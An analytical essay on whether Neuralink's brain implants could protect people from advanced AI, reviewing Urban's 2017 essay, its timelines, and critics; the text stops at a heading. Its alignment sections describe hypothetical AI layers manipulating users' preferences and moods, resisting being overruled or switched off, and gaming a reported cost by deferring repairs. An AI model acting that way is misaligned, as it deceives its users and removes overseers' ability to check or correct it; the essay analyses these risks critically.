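Some of the scientists may have shared Musk's fear without joining because of it. Among his colleagues at Neuralink, the clearest sign of that fear comes from Shivon Zilis, who wasn't a co-founder. Zilis advised Musk on OpenAI, was working at Neuralink by November 2018 and later became its director of operations and special projects. In February 2018, Zilis told Musk in a text message that there was "a very low probability of a good future" unless someone slowed Demis Hassabis down. The message is as strong as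 anything Musk wrote himself. But Zilis was urging Musk to use his influence on Hassabis, called slowing Hassabis down the only clearly good action available, and didn't mention an implant.

By January 2022 only Seo and Merolla remained of the eight. Several of those who had left were still building brain interfaces elsewhere, so they evidently cared about the technology apart from Musk's argument for it. Rapoport had co-founded Precision Neuroscience to develop less invasive implants, Sabes was leading another brain-interface company, and Hodak had started Science Corporation.

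Hodak was Neuralink's president until early 2021, according to *Max Hodak* (Nuwer, 2026). In a December 2025 interview, transcribed as *Max Hodak (co-founder Neuralink)* (2025), he described medical uses for implants in the near term. His current company's main product is a chip placed under the retina, which had allowed people who could no longer recognise faces to read again. Beyond that, he was interested in living longer. He said the brain was the only organ he really cared about, and that if doctors could keep it healthy and connected, the rest of the body could become replaceable parts.

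Asked whether people would one day merge with AI, Hodak said yes, depending on what that meant. His version depends on solving the binding problem, the question of how billions of separate neurons produce one unified experience. If that happened, he suggested, engineers might add a "third hemisphere" to the brain and "redraw the border" of where a person begins and ends. He thought this very possible within a decade.

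That is close to Musk's digital layer, but Hodak didn't suggest that people need it for protection. Musk thinks the main obstacle is the slow link between person and machine, while Hodak thinks it is some physics of experience that nobody yet understands. If Hodak is right, a much faster link might still leave the user with an AI that feels like a separate thing. He also found it hard to imagine healthy 30-year-olds having such serious brain surgery soon, which is a problem for any plan to protect people in general.

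### Kernel

Bryan Johnson, who had co-founded the payments company Braintree, started the brain-interface company Kernel in 2016, the same year as Neuralink and also with AI in mind. Johnson told Statt that if humanity were to choose one thing to work on, it should be human intelligence, and "specifically, the ability to co-evolve with artificial intelligence". But he saw AI more as an opportunity than a threat. He wanted people to be able to improve their brains, much as programmers constantly modify and upgrade their algorithms and biologists had learned to work with the genome.

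Musk and Johnson both thought improving human cognition was the surest way forward, and both companies expected to begin with medicine. Nobody could have told from their early plans which founder was afraid of AI, but their motives affect what would count as success. Johnson would still have been right if Kernel took forty years to produce a device that improved memory. Musk's hedge has a deadline he doesn't control, because it depends on how quickly other people build AI.

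## The 2017 Wait But Why essay: how it presented the company and its timetable

When Musk confirmed Neuralink's name in March 2017, he promised a long piece about the company in about a week. Wait But Why's *Neuralink and the Brain's Magical Future* appeared a little over three weeks later, on 20 April. It runs to about 36,000 words, with stick-figure drawings and plenty of swearing. Its author, Tim Urban, explained why Musk had founded the company, what its engineers would have to achieve, and when Musk expected them to achieve it. The timetable matters because the hedge against AI risk depends on it.

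### Urban's arrangement with Neuralink

Urban had already covered Tesla and SpaceX in the same way, in posts of 25,000 to 40,000 words, after Musk came across his blog and got in touch. About a year later, Musk's chief of staff, Sam Teller, offered him similar access to a new company working on brain interfaces. In an interview for Heleo, Urban told the critic Virginia Heffernan that he met Musk and the seven other founders "extensively, multiple times".

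Urban said he had never taken money from Musk or signed a contract or non-disclosure agreement. Neuralink read the essay before he published it, but only to catch mistakes and trade secrets. He said Musk's companies had never asked him to make them look better, but admitted that he probably wouldn't have written about Neuralink if he were going to be very critical of it.

The essay is strong evidence of what Musk wanted the public to understand about Neuralink, since it quotes him at length and his staff had a chance to correct it. It is weaker evidence that the plan would work. Urban talked to outside neuroscientists and to Ramez Naam, a novelist with a background in software, and reported their doubts about the timing, but he quoted nobody who doubted that an implant would protect people from AI.

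### From jellyfish to superintelligence

Urban thought readers couldn't understand why Musk wanted a brain implant until they understood brains, so he built up to it in six parts.

Part 1 begins 600 million years ago with the jellyfish and its simple nerve net, and moves through flatworms and early mammals to human language. Language let each generation add to what the last one knew. Writing, printing and the internet sped this up until, in Urban's telling, humanity worked like a single organism, which he calls the Human Colossus. He says its one motive is to create value and its latest project is a machine that can think. He does not present AI as a danger at this point, and he then drops the subject for most of the essay.

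Part 2 describes the brain and how little anyone knows about it. The neuroscientist Jeff Lichtman asks his students how far science has come if everything we need to know about the brain is a mile. His answer is about three inches. Part 3 compares the existing ways of recording from the brain by how many neurons they cover, how much detail they give and how much surgery they need. None did well on all three. A brain scanner covers the whole brain, but it has a delay of about a second, and each small cube it measures averages the blood flow of some 40,000 neurons. A very sharp needle can follow only one neuron.

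Part 4 introduces Neuralink and its engineering problems. In Part 5, Urban imagines life with a whole-brain interface, which he calls a "wizard hat". This ideal BCI could communicate with essentially all the brain's neurons. A hiker could share the view, the breeze and the smell of the trees with her husband at home, and people could know a fact just by wanting to know it. Urban doesn't explain until Part 6 that Musk founded the company because of AI. Musk believed that a close enough link would make an AI system part of the person instead of a rival.

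This order makes the essay more persuasive. By Part 6, Musk has told readers that they are already cyborgs, since leaving a phone behind feels like missing a limb, and Urban has spent thousands of words on the pleasures of telepathy. An implant already seems like the natural next step before the essay considers whether it would make people safer. The order also meant that readers who stopped early could mistake Neuralink for a telepathy company. Four days after the essay appeared, Fortune's *Elon Musk’s Neuralink* (2017) introduced a video debate about the company by citing Musk's forecast of a product in about four years. It named Kernel and Facebook as competitors but didn't mention AI risk.

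### Selling medical devices to start an industry

According to Urban, Musk starts with a change that he thinks would improve humanity's prospects and works backwards to a business. Big changes happen fastest when whole industries work on them, and industries do that only when they can make money from it. So Musk looks for a field where most of the ingredients are ready but a technical shortcoming holds everyone back, then founds a company to remove the obstacle. Urban compares this to striking a match over a pile of logs. The company supports itself by selling something while it works on the problem.

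Urban presents Tesla as the model for Neuralink. In the nine years after Tesla released its first car, he writes, the share of major carmakers with an electric car went from zero to almost all. Neuralink would likewise sell implants to patients, use the work to improve its technology, and show other companies that there was a market. Urban gives its goal as "to accelerate the advent" of a whole-brain interface, which Neuralink didn't have to build itself.

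This is a sensible way to get a hard technology built, and it explains how a company registered for "medical research" could have been about AI all along. But competitors needn't share the motives of the company that started the industry. This matters much more for implants than for Tesla's environmental aim, because an electric car burns no petrol whatever its maker's motives. A competitor could sell millions of implants for gaming or for treating depression without giving anyone an AI layer that followed their wishes, and so without providing the protection Musk wanted.

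Urban's picture of the Human Colossus raises another difficulty. He writes that humanity builds the future as quickly as possible, without taking special care to make the transition safe, and that this is why Musk worries about AI. Musk's plan relies on the same appetite for profitable technology to produce the implants. But an AI company can reach a new customer through a web page, while an implant company has to run years of trials and then find a surgeon. If both industries grow as fast as funding allows, AI should easily outpace implants.

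### A million neurons and a machine like Lasik

Neuralink's team told Urban that an interface that could change the world might record a million neurons at once. He had also heard that 100,000 would be enough for many useful devices. In 2017 the most anyone could record at once was about 500, using a couple of hundred electrodes. Even a million neurons would be far from a whole-brain interface, since that is only one in 20,000 of the neurons in the cortex.

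An electrode has to be within about 50 micrometres of a neuron, half the width of a hair, to follow it individually, so recording far more neurons requires electrodes in far more places. With the arrays of 2017, a million electrodes would have been the size of a baseball. Neuralink would have to shrink the electrodes, power the implant without a wire through the skin, and fit amplifiers and data compression inside it. It would also have to stop the brain from covering the electrodes in scar tissue.

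Musk's other target was to have an automated machine do the surgery, "like Lasik", the laser eye operation, because otherwise the shortage of neurosurgeons would limit how many people could have an implant. Urban also found Lasik's growth encouraging, from about 20,000 patients a year when it was new to 2 million a year 20 years later.

Urban also worked out how long reaching a million neurons might take. If the number starts at 500 and doubles every T years, it is 500 × 2^(t/T) after t years, and reaching a million takes log₂ 2,000 ≈ 11 doublings. That would take about 16 years at the pace of Moore's law, the trend in which the number of transistors on a computer chip had doubled about every 18 months. But the neuroscientists Ian Stevenson and Konrad Kording found that the number of neurons in the largest recordings from any animal had doubled only every 7.4 years over the previous 50 years.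 At that pace, a million is about 81 years away. The same calculation gives dates for the smaller target of 100,000 neurons and for the whole brain, which Urban puts at roughly 100 billion.

| Neurons recorded at once | Doublings from 500 | Year reached, doubling every 18 months | Year reached, doubling every 7.4 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 7.6 | 2029 | 2074 |
| 1 million | 11.0 | 2034 | 2098 |
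| 100 billion | 27.6 | 2059 | 2221 |

Urban acknowledged that the slower trend would never start a revolution. He thought Neuralink's main task was to find something that would do for electrodes what the integrated circuit had done for transistors. He listed some promising work elsewhere, including a US military project to fit a million electrodes into a device the size of two stacked nickels. But none of it had yet changed the trend, and electrodes might not improve the way chips did. Engineers could keep shrinking transistors because they didn't have to put them anywhere in particular. An electrode of any size has to sit beside a living neuron, and each extra one pushes some tissue aside.

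### Musk's dates and his deadline

Musk told Urban that Neuralink aimed to sell a product for certain severe brain injuries, caused by strokes, cancer or conditions present from birth, "in about four years", or around 2021. He thought people with no disability would be able to use the technology in 8 to 10 years, between 2025 and 2027. He said this depended heavily on regulators and on how well the devices worked in people with disabilities.

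These dates look very ambitious beside Urban's arithmetic. To get from 500 neurons to a million in 8 to 10 years, the number would have to double every 9 to 11 months. Even reaching 100,000 would require doubling every 13 to 16 months, which is faster than Moore's law. Healthy people might have been willing to use a much simpler device, but it wouldn't have given Musk his hedge. He told Urban that joining a person to an AI would be "kind of pointless" if the connection were too slow.

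Musk didn't say when he expected superintelligence, only that he didn't want it to develop "too far" before people could merge with it. But when Urban asked why he chose brain interfaces over genetics, which might also make people more intelligent, Musk said genetics was too slow, because a human takes 20 years to become an adult, and "We just don't have that amount of time." If 20 years from 2017 was too long, the implants had to be ready well before 2037.

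Neuralink's plan does badly by that standard. On the optimistic trend, engineers would first record a million neurons in 2034, leaving at most three years to test the device, get it approved and put it into people. On the trend that Stevenson and Kording observed, they would miss the deadline by about 60 years. Musk also wanted the implant to be widely used, and spoke of "billions of individual human-AI symbiotes". If surgeons implanted 2 million people a year, the rate that Lasik took 20 years to reach, the first billion would take 500 years.

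Naam thought it might be 50 years before people began getting implants for reasons other than disability, and that mass adoption would take longer, though he said he hoped he was wrong. If he is right, implants will take longer than genetics, which Musk rejected as too slow.

Musk seems to have been nearly alone in his hurry. Urban found that people in the field had many motives for working on brain interfaces but "rarely" felt any urgency. He wrote that getting Neuralink's team to describe the distant future was like pulling teeth.

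### Regalado's rebuttal

In MIT Technology Review's *With Neuralink, Elon Musk Promises Human-to-Human Telepathy. Don’t Believe It*, Antonio Regalado called Musk's dates "pure malarkey". His main complaint was that Musk hadn't said how he would get from the crude implants of 2017 to the wizard hat. Most of the neuroscientists and entrepreneurs he asked declined to comment because there were no technical details. The fastest brain typing at the time was 8 words a minute, which Krishna Shenoy's team at Stanford had reached after a decade of effort, using electrodes inside the brains of paralysed volunteers.

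Regalado then compared Neuralink with a company that had brought a brain implant to market. NeuroPace started in 1997 to develop a device that detects an oncoming epileptic seizure and stops it with a pulse of current. Regulators did not approve it until 2013, 16 years later, even though it treated a serious illness for which brain surgery was already common. Regalado thought regulators would want extraordinary evidence of safety before allowing implants in healthy people, since opening anyone's skull puts their life at risk. He and his colleagues knew of only one healthy person who had received a brain implant, a scientist experimenting on himself in Central America, and it had caused life-threatening complications.

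Regalado saw some merit in the idea. Computers already helped people with implants type by finishing their words, and a robotic arm could fill in the details of a movement from a rough signal. He could imagine an AI that completed thoughts similarly. Several people also told him that Musk's money might be what the field needed to leave the laboratory. He objected to the dates, but he didn't ask what a delay would mean for protection against AI.

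### The forecasts in December 2026

Neuralink didn't have a product on the market in 2021, and it still doesn't. It put its first implant into a person on 28 January 2024, almost seven years after the essay. In *The Merge*, Vance describes the operation on Noland Arbaugh, who had been paralysed from the neck down since an accident in 2016. The implant lets him move a cursor by thinking about it.

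In November 2026 Neuralink announced that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved its first pivotal trial, the large study a company needs before it can ask to sell a device. The trial is for people with ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement. Silverman, in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*, quotes Neuralink's figure of "30+ participants" so far and notes that the implant is still investigational. A 16-year timeline like NeuroPace's, counted from Neuralink's founding, would end in 2032. Regalado's comparison looks about right, since the pivotal trial is only now beginning.

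Musk's forecast for people without disabilities will almost certainly not come true by its deadline of April 2027. Neuralink's *Clinical Trials* page lists studies only for people with paralysis, severe speech impairment or severe vision impairment. The vision study hasn't begun. On 3 December 2026 Musk said the first human implant of Blindsight, which stimulates the visual cortex, was coming soon. zhangguanghua (2026), in *Elon Musk Says First Neuralink Blindsight Implant Is Coming Soon*, expected it before the end of the year but found no vision trial among those Neuralink had registered. An AI layer would have to put information into the brain as well as take it out, and Neuralink hasn't yet reported human results from an implant designed to do that.

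The electrode count has also grown slowly. Neuralink's N1 implant, which Arbaugh received, has 1,024 electrodes. If the number of neurons recorded had kept pace with Moore's law, it would have grown from 500 in 2017 to about 42,000 by December 2026. On the slower trend, it would have reached about 1,200. The comparison is rough, because one electrode may pick up several neurons or none, but the N1 is much nearer the slower trend. Making electrodes may not have been the main obstacle, since Musk wrote in 2018 of about 6,000 in a monkey's brain. Building a device that can safely stay in a person for years is harder.

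Neuralink has got about halfway to a machine like Lasik. A robot sews the electrode threads into the brain, but a surgeon first removes a circular piece of the skull, so the shortage of neurosurgeons that worried Musk would still limit how many people could get the implant. The waiting list has passed 10,000, according to zhangguanghua, and Neuralink is hiring a head of manufacturing. There is also something of an industry now, as Musk hoped. On 1 December StairMed, a Chinese company, announced that its own implant trial had achieved more than 80 Chinese characters a minute at over 95 per cent accuracy. These are good medical achievements, but they don't join anyone to an AI in Musk's sense.

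AI has advanced much faster than Neuralink, which has gone from no patients in 2017 to a few dozen. Musk's evidence of AI's progress in 2017 was AlphaGo, Google's Go program, which had gone from beating one champion to beating every leading player in about a year. He said AI couldn't yet win at more open-ended video games such as Dota 2 but would be able to, and OpenAI's system beat the Dota 2 world champions in April 2019. General-purpose systems now finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have solved famous open problems in mathematics. Musk asked only that people be able to merge with superintelligence before it had gone too far, so it may be too early to say that he has missed his deadline.

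### Doug Hill's objection

Many of Urban's readers loved the essay, and some called it "a masterpiece" in the comments, but Doug Hill criticized it on his technology blog, The Question Concerning Technology. Hill concluded that Neuralink was both a defence against AI and a surrender to it, since Musk had decided that AI couldn't be stopped and that people had better join it. He complained that Urban took 32,000 words to reach this point, and thought the length might explain why mainstream outlets had said so little about the essay. His complaint is a little unfair, as Urban discusses Neuralink's engineering well before then, but Urban does leave the reason for the company very late.

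Hill also counted the words Urban wrote about the dangers of the implants themselves, and found 321. They cover online trolls, software crashes, and hackers who might steal or insert thoughts. Urban called the paragraph on hackers the scariest in the essay, but he expected a "brain security" industry to deal with such attacks and argued that new technology almost always helps more people than it harms. Hill rightly found this odd in an essay about saving people from a technology. There is little need for a hedge against AI if new technology can be trusted to turn out well, and if AI might be an exception, a device that connects it to the brain might be one too.

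Hill's best objection concerns a diagram of Neuralink's strategy. A row of boxes leads from the company's starting point, through a self-supporting business and the match that ignites an industry, to the wizard hat. The next box, labelled "Result of the Goal", contains only a question mark, and is followed by "Increased Chance of a Good Future". Hill accepted the question mark but called the step to a better future "an article of faith".

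Hill suspected that Urban's relationship with Musk had shaped the essay, and complained that Urban hadn't explained the relationship. Urban's answers to Heffernan address the money, though his remark about not writing critical pieces partly supports Hill's suspicion. The closest thing to a reply on the question of faith is an exchange in the essay itself. Urban told Musk that even with a whole-brain interface, a computer would still think vastly faster than a person. Musk conceded the interface wouldn't solve every problem but said it was "directionally correct", and asked why anyone would go in any other direction.

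That is a fair answer to someone who wants a perfect solution, but not to Hill, who doubted the direction. Musk had already tried two of the other directions when he called for regulation and paid for safety research. To prefer the implant, he needed a reason to think that people become safer as their connection to AI gets faster.

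## The essay's central argument: would a merged AI stop being a separate threat?

Musk gave his reason in "The Great Merger", Part 6 of Urban's Wait But Why essay. His argument is spread across several long quotations, with Urban's commentary in between, but it amounts to five claims and a conclusion.

1. AI will far surpass human intelligence, and nobody can stop people from building it.
2. A separate AI of that kind may have goals contrary to people's interests, and people may be unable to control it.
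3. The faster the link between a person and an AI, the more closely the two are integrated.
4. A closely integrated AI is no longer separate. It is part of the person, and stands to the cortex as the cortex stands to the limbic system.
5. An AI that is part of a person won't turn on that person.

Conclusion: faster links between people and AI make AI less dangerous.

Musk made the first four claims outright. The conclusion also requires the fifth, which he came close to stating when he told Urban that the more an AI is "other", "the more likely it is to turn on us".

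He had come to the first claim reluctantly. In 2015 he told Urban that "we shouldn't build" superintelligent AI. Two years later he said that his attempts to sound the alarm had clearly had no impact, so he would have to help develop AI "in a way that's good".

The second claim is still in dispute. A writer reviewing Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in Lawfare objects that nobody has settled how hard alignment is or whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity. This doubt doesn't weaken Musk's argument much, because he told Urban only that AI might go rogue, and a hedge can be worth having against something that may never happen. His argument depends far more on what he thought would change once a person merged with an AI.

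### Two meanings of the digital tertiary layer

Musk used "digital tertiary layer" for two different things, one of which is hardware. A whole-brain interface would put the functions of a phone inside the head, and its electrodes would become a new brain structure beside the limbic system and the cortex. In this sense people nearly have the layer already. Futurism's *Here's Everything You Need to Know about Elon Musk's Human/AI Brain Merge* cites Musk's remark that a computer or phone is a tertiary layer "in a sense", and interprets Neuralink's goal as cutting out the middleman.

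Some plans for a merger involve little more than this. In September 2026 the futurist Ray Kurzweil joined Subsense, a start-up that wants to connect people's brains to computers with nanoparticles they would snort. He said the ultimate aim was to merge the smartphone with the brain, according to Fortune's *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup* (2026).

The other meaning is that the AI becomes part of the self. Urban points out that people experience the thoughts passing through their cortex, not the tissue itself. He expects that the user of a whole-brain interface would likewise notice only the information coming through the electrodes, much of it from a customised AI system in the cloud. Musk thought this system could feel like part of the user: "It's not some thing that you offload to, it's you."

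Urban explains this with hunger. People say "I'm hungry", not "my limbic system is hungry". Similarly, when the AI solved a problem, the user would say "I got it", and if the AI disagreed with the user's plan, the argument would feel like thinking.

Musk's argument depends on the second meaning, because moving a phone's functions into the head leaves the AI at the other end of the connection as separate as before.

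Urban had trouble staying convinced of the second meaning. At first he pictured a voice in his head, or an AI he could think together with, and both still seemed like somebody else. The idea "suddenly clicked" one night while he was rereading Musk's quotes, but when he tried to explain it to a friend the next day, he left them both confused. He compared it to the relativity of time, which makes sense to him only for a second. He ended up somewhere between believing Musk and "taking his word for it", partly because Musk knows how to colonise Mars, though that does little to qualify Musk on this subject.

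The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives a better reason to think that an AI could come to feel like part of its user. In *Human Compatible* (2019), he observes that engineers once expected to have to understand the brain's code before they could connect a robot arm or replace a cochlea. They mostly did not need to, because the brain learns to move the arm and to make sense of the implant's signals. It might learn to use an AI in the same way.

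But a familiar device can still be a tool. Erler and Müller (2025), in *AI as IA*, distinguish tools from enhancements by asking whether the person's own abilities have improved. A calculator does the arithmetic for its user, so it doesn't make the user better at arithmetic. By this test, an AI that sends finished answers into the brain also looks like a tool, whatever the user says on receiving them. Erler and Müller mention a possible reply based on the extended mind thesis, which holds that an outside object can be part of someone's mind if it plays the right role in their thinking. They also find it unclear how Musk's merger is supposed to happen.

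### Whether a faster link gives control

Musk told Urban that if the link were too slow, the AI would "go by itself" because people would be too slow to talk to. But an AI that waits for instructions does so because its developers built it that way. A coding agent, for example, can sit idle all weekend until someone answers its question. If a system tends to ignore slow people, a faster link is unlikely to change that, since people will still be far slower than the system.

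Checking an AI's work is tedious, and a user who finds it too slow may give up and let the AI act alone. If an implant made checking quicker, people would probably do more of it.

The pseudonymous writer niplav, who disclaims expertise in neuroscience and alignment, discusses merging in *Brain-Computer Interfaces and AI Alignment*, a post on LessWrong, a forum with a long-standing interest in AI risk. Niplav concludes that most proposals for merging are proposals for faster interaction. A person at a keyboard can already rate an AI's behaviour or inspect its internal workings. If none of that makes the AI safe, doing it faster won't make the AI much safer.

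According to the post, an implant would speed people up by a fixed factor, while AI keeps improving. Suppose a person can check an amount c of an AI's work each day, and the AI produces an amount w, so the share checked is c/w. An implant that makes checking k times faster raises the share to kc/w. If w doubles every T years, the share is back where it started after T × log₂ k years. One doubling of the AI's output therefore cancels out an implant that doubles the speed of checking. Musk hoped for improvements of "orders of magnitude". A thousandfold improvement would last for about ten doublings, or ten years if output doubled annually. That would be well worth having, but only if people could understand information, as well as receive it, a thousand times faster.

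A fast link also doesn't settle whether the person or the AI is in charge. *Position* (Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou, 2026) defends an idea close to Musk's, that people should treat AI as part of the self. It suggests measuring how closely a person and an AI are joined by calculating the mutual information between their decisions, which is how much one party's decisions reveal about the other's. But mutual information is symmetric. If both parties answer a series of yes-or-no questions, with each answer equally likely, and they always agree, the mutual information is one bit per question whether the AI copies the person or the person copies the AI.

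Gutoreva and colleagues offer a second measure: how far the person's conclusions depart from the AI's suggestions. This better shows who is following whom. Musk judged integration by bandwidth alone, so a person who did whatever the AI suggested could count as perfectly merged.

Even an AI that obeyed every command might not give people what they need. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) makes this point with a farmer who can't cook and so goes hungry after a great harvest. Someone with an obedient AI layer would still have to know what to ask for and what to do with the result.

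### The alignment problem inside the head

Developers give an AI its goals by training it, but it doesn't always learn the goals they intended. Connecting the AI to a brain doesn't undo the training. Russell treats merging as the extreme form of human–machine teamwork, and says that a team will fail if its members' objectives aren't aligned. Calling for teams, or for a merger, therefore highlights the alignment problem without solving it.

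Since nobody had explained how merging would make AI safer, niplav tried to work out what it might mean. One possibility is that the AI proposes outcomes, the implant reads how much the person likes each one, and the AI works towards those the person likes most.

But an AI can also get high ratings by changing the judge's preferences. Russell describes something similar in social media algorithms, which companies designed to maximise clicks. Working only through a screen, the algorithms learned to change users' preferences, because it is easier to predict what people with more predictable tastes will click on.

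An implant that can stimulate the brain would give an AI a more direct way to influence its user. According to *Fiduciary AI for the Future of Brain-Technology Interactions* (2025), a model inside a brain-computer interface that was optimized for speed or engagement might learn to nudge its user's moods and choices. The user might not notice, or might make up reasons for choices that resulted from the nudging.

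Another possibility is that the person can overrule the AI. Russell argues that a machine with almost any objective has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it's "hard to fetch the coffee if you're dead". By the same reasoning, a merged AI with its own goals would have a reason to get rid of a human partner who might overrule it. As niplav acknowledges, this assumes that the AI pursues its goals single-mindedly, which not every AI would necessarily do. But Musk can't just assume that his AI layer would be different.

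A third version leaves long-term planning to the person and short-term work to the AI. This is more promising, because misaligned goals could do the most harm in long-term planning. However, it gives up much of the benefit of having a superintelligence, and it may not require a brain implant.

In all these versions, an implant that only read from the brain would be fairly safe, since the AI would have no direct way to take over the person's nervous system. But an AI that feels like "you" has to put thoughts into your head, so Musk's plan depends on the access that would make a misaligned AI more dangerous. A commenter on *Biological superintelligence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls this the "Dr. Octopus" problem, after the Spider-Man villain whose mechanical arms take control of him.

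An AI could be part of a person and still work against them, though Musk might answer that being part of the person would keep it from being misaligned. A smoker's craving belongs to the smoker and feels like "I want a cigarette", but it can still kill them. Urban gives the example of procrastination, in which the limbic system pushes a person to put off work that the cortex pushes them to do. He says this feels like one person struggling to be disciplined. The limbic system can still win. If the AI layer had different goals from the rest of the person, the struggle might feel just as internal, and the AI would be much more persuasive than the limbic system.

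An AI that feels like somebody else might even be safer. Gutoreva and colleagues discuss source monitoring, or how people track where their beliefs came from. People can discount a claim if they remember that it came from a salesman, but they lose that chance with an AI's answer if they say "I got it" and treat the answer as their own. So the more Musk succeeded in making the AI feel like part of the user, the harder it would be for the user to notice its bad advice.

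Gutoreva and colleagues see this danger, and call handing over judgement without reflection "cognitive surrender". They want people to keep setting goals and making value judgements, and AI to justify its claims and show how uncertain those claims are. These requirements are sensible, but people can meet them only if they can still tell the AI's contributions from their own, which the user Urban imagines can't do.

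### Why the cortex serves the limbic system

Musk said a merged AI would have the same relationship to the cortex that the cortex has to the limbic system. The analogy supports his argument in one respect, because the limbic system supplies many of a person's wants and the more capable cortex works to satisfy them. If an AI worked to satisfy the whole person's wants in the same way, its greater intelligence wouldn't matter.

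niplav calls the comparison "leaky", because the limbic system isn't well described as a more intelligent optimiser than the cortex with different goals. This seems to have Musk's comparison backwards. He put the AI in the place of the cortex, and the human cortex in the place of the limbic system. But the objection still works when turned round, since the cortex isn't well described as a more intelligent newcomer with goals of its own either.

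The two work together because they evolved in the same animals and depend on the same body. An animal whose cortex ignored hunger or fear would have left few descendants, so evolution had hundreds of millions of years to weed out cortexes that served the animal badly. The two also develop together from before birth and cannot separate. By contrast, a company would train an AI layer for its own purposes. The layer would run in a data centre and could keep running after its user died.

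In his 2026 TED talk *Why humans should merge with AI*, the entrepreneur D. Scott Phoenix also uses evolutionary biology to argue for merging, and urges people to "eat the AI". The most famous case of something like this is the mitochondrion, which supplies energy inside nearly all animal and plant cells. Its ancestors were free-living bacteria that ended up inside another cell. Mitochondria have since lost most of their genes and can't live on their own, so they generally do well only when the cell does.

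If engineers could make an AI depend on its user in that way, merging would give it a reason to keep the user alive, but not necessarily happy or free. Developers would have to build that dependence deliberately, because a fast link alone wouldn't create it.

The comparison is also less comforting than Musk made it sound. People don't always satisfy the limbic system's urges. When fear or low mood gets in the way of their plans, they may take a pill to change it. They drink diet cola to satisfy a taste for sugar without consuming any. They often have good reasons, but those reasons come mostly from the cortex. If an AI treated the human cortex as the cortex treats the limbic system, it might adjust people's wishes whenever they became inconvenient.

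Kurzweil looks forward to an even more unequal arrangement. In a passage Russell quotes, he predicts that the non-biological part of a merged mind will be able to "model, simulate and understand fully the biological part". But a system that understands someone completely can predict what they will agree to, and a person who can't understand the system is in a poor position to steer it.

### A plan the person can't check

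Suppose Ana runs a city's water supply and has the AI layer Musk described. She wants clean water at a lower cost. Her AI layer works out a ten-year plan involving thousands of changes to pumps, chemical doses and contracts, and the reasoning behind it would take ten million words to write out. At 250 words a minute, Ana would need 667 hours to read it, about four months of working days. If her implant let her read a hundred times faster, she could finish in a day.

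That would help Ana read the plan, but the harder part is judging whether the hydraulic models are right, whether the plan leaves out something she cares about, and what the contracts will allow in eight years. If she can't judge these things herself, she has to rely on the AI layer's summary. Because the AI feels like part of her, she may experience the summary as her own conviction that the plan is good.

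If the AI layer has the same goal as Ana, the city gets cleaner, cheaper water. But its training may have left it with a slightly different goal, such as lowering the reported cost, and it may have found a way to do this by postponing repairs until after the ten years are up. In both cases, Ana has the same implant with the same bandwidth, feels that she thought of the plan herself, and approves it. The only difference is the AI's goal, which Ana can't detect from her own experience.

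According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), people can keep a system safe by intervening only if they have enough information to recognise a problem, enough time to respond and a workable way to stop the system. The implant saves Ana some time and gives her more information, but that information comes from the AI she needs to check. The implant may well make the AI harder to stop, because switching off the AI layer would mean losing what now feels like most of her own mind, along with her ability to run the waterworks.

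Ana doesn't have to understand the whole plan to be safe. She could limit what the AI layer is allowed to change, have a separate system monitor the water, and rehearse running the pumps by hand. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* recommends such measures instead of human approval for every action. They would probably protect the city better than a faster link. But they work by treating the AI as something that might be wrong or disloyal, and none of them requires an implant.

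### Whether the AI would be "you"

The philosopher Susan Schneider thinks Musk has overlooked the older question of what makes someone the same person over time. In *Would You Survive a Merger with AI?* (Nautilus, 2019), she sets out several answers, which have different consequences for his claim that the AI "would be you".

If a person is essentially a body and brain, an AI in the cloud can't be part of that person, however fast the connection. If the self is an illusion, as some philosophers think, there is no "you" for the AI to become part of. Musk's claim fits best with the theory that a person is a psychological pattern, made up of things such as memories and habits of thought. An AI that was thoroughly integrated into someone's thinking might count as part of that pattern.

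But on that theory people can also lose themselves by changing too much. Schneider warns that "after too many changes, the person who remains may not even be you". In *The Future of the Mind* she imagines someone who adds a chip to improve their memory, then another to connect to the internet, and keeps going. It isn't clear when the original person is gone. This complicates Musk's argument, because a modest AI layer would leave people far behind the best AI. A layer powerful enough to keep up would do nearly all the thinking, so the human being he wanted to protect might be a small part of what survived.

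This is a weaker objection than the one about alignment. People change enormously between the ages of five and fifty, and few regard it as a kind of death. If someone chose each change freely and still cared about the same things afterwards, it might not matter much whether a philosopher would call them the same person. Schneider's most striking example is a man in a novel who has his mind copied into an android and is dismayed to find that he is still in his old body. That is a problem for uploading, in which a computer runs a copy of someone's mind, but Musk's implant would leave the brain where it was.

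Copying causes a different problem for Musk, though. A company could keep running a customised AI after its user had died, or put a second copy to work elsewhere. Either would be a powerful AI with no person attached, which is what he originally feared.

### AI with no human part

Even if merging worked perfectly, some people would build AI without it. niplav expects these separate AIs to outcompete merged people once AI is better than humans at most of what a task requires, because the human part would then slow the merged person down.

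If a job takes an AI one minute and a merged person has to add ten minutes of human thought, the merged person needs 11 minutes, 11 times as long as the AI alone. If the separate AI and the merged person's AI layer both become ten times faster, the AI needs 0.1 minutes and the merged person needs 10.1, which is 101 times as long. The faster AI layer saves the merged person only 0.9 minutes, because the human thought still takes ten.

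Many defenders of merging make an easier comparison, between merged and unmerged people. Phoenix predicted at TED that for people who hold out while their colleagues get implants, "the advantages of integration will be hard to compete with", according to a news story on the Center for Genetics and Society's website (2026). The Nation (2026) quotes a similar threat from Kurzweil, that if you don't upgrade yourself, "you won't be around for very long to influence the debate". They may both be right that merged people would have the advantage, but Musk was worried about AI, which could still beat merged and unmerged people alike.

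Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap* (2024) has a better argument for merged people. Much human skill is tacit, meaning that people can't write it down, and a direct link to the brain might let an AI use it. A merged person would then have an advantage over an AI working alone, and it might last for a while in jobs that depend on experience. But the advantage would shrink as AI systems gained their own experience or were trained on recordings from merged people's brains.

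Another proposal is to make the artificial part bigger. *Assessing Human Intelligence Augmentation Strategies Using Brain Machine Interfaces and Brain Organoids* (2025) favours adding to the brain over replacing parts of it, because an add-on is less restricted by the brain's limits and can grow as AI improves. That could close much of the gap, but only if the add-on did more and more without the brain. In a conflict with a rogue AI, the add-on would then do most of the fighting. Its power and loyalty would protect the user, and an equally powerful and loyal AI could provide the same protection from outside the user's head.

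### What "directionally correct" concedes

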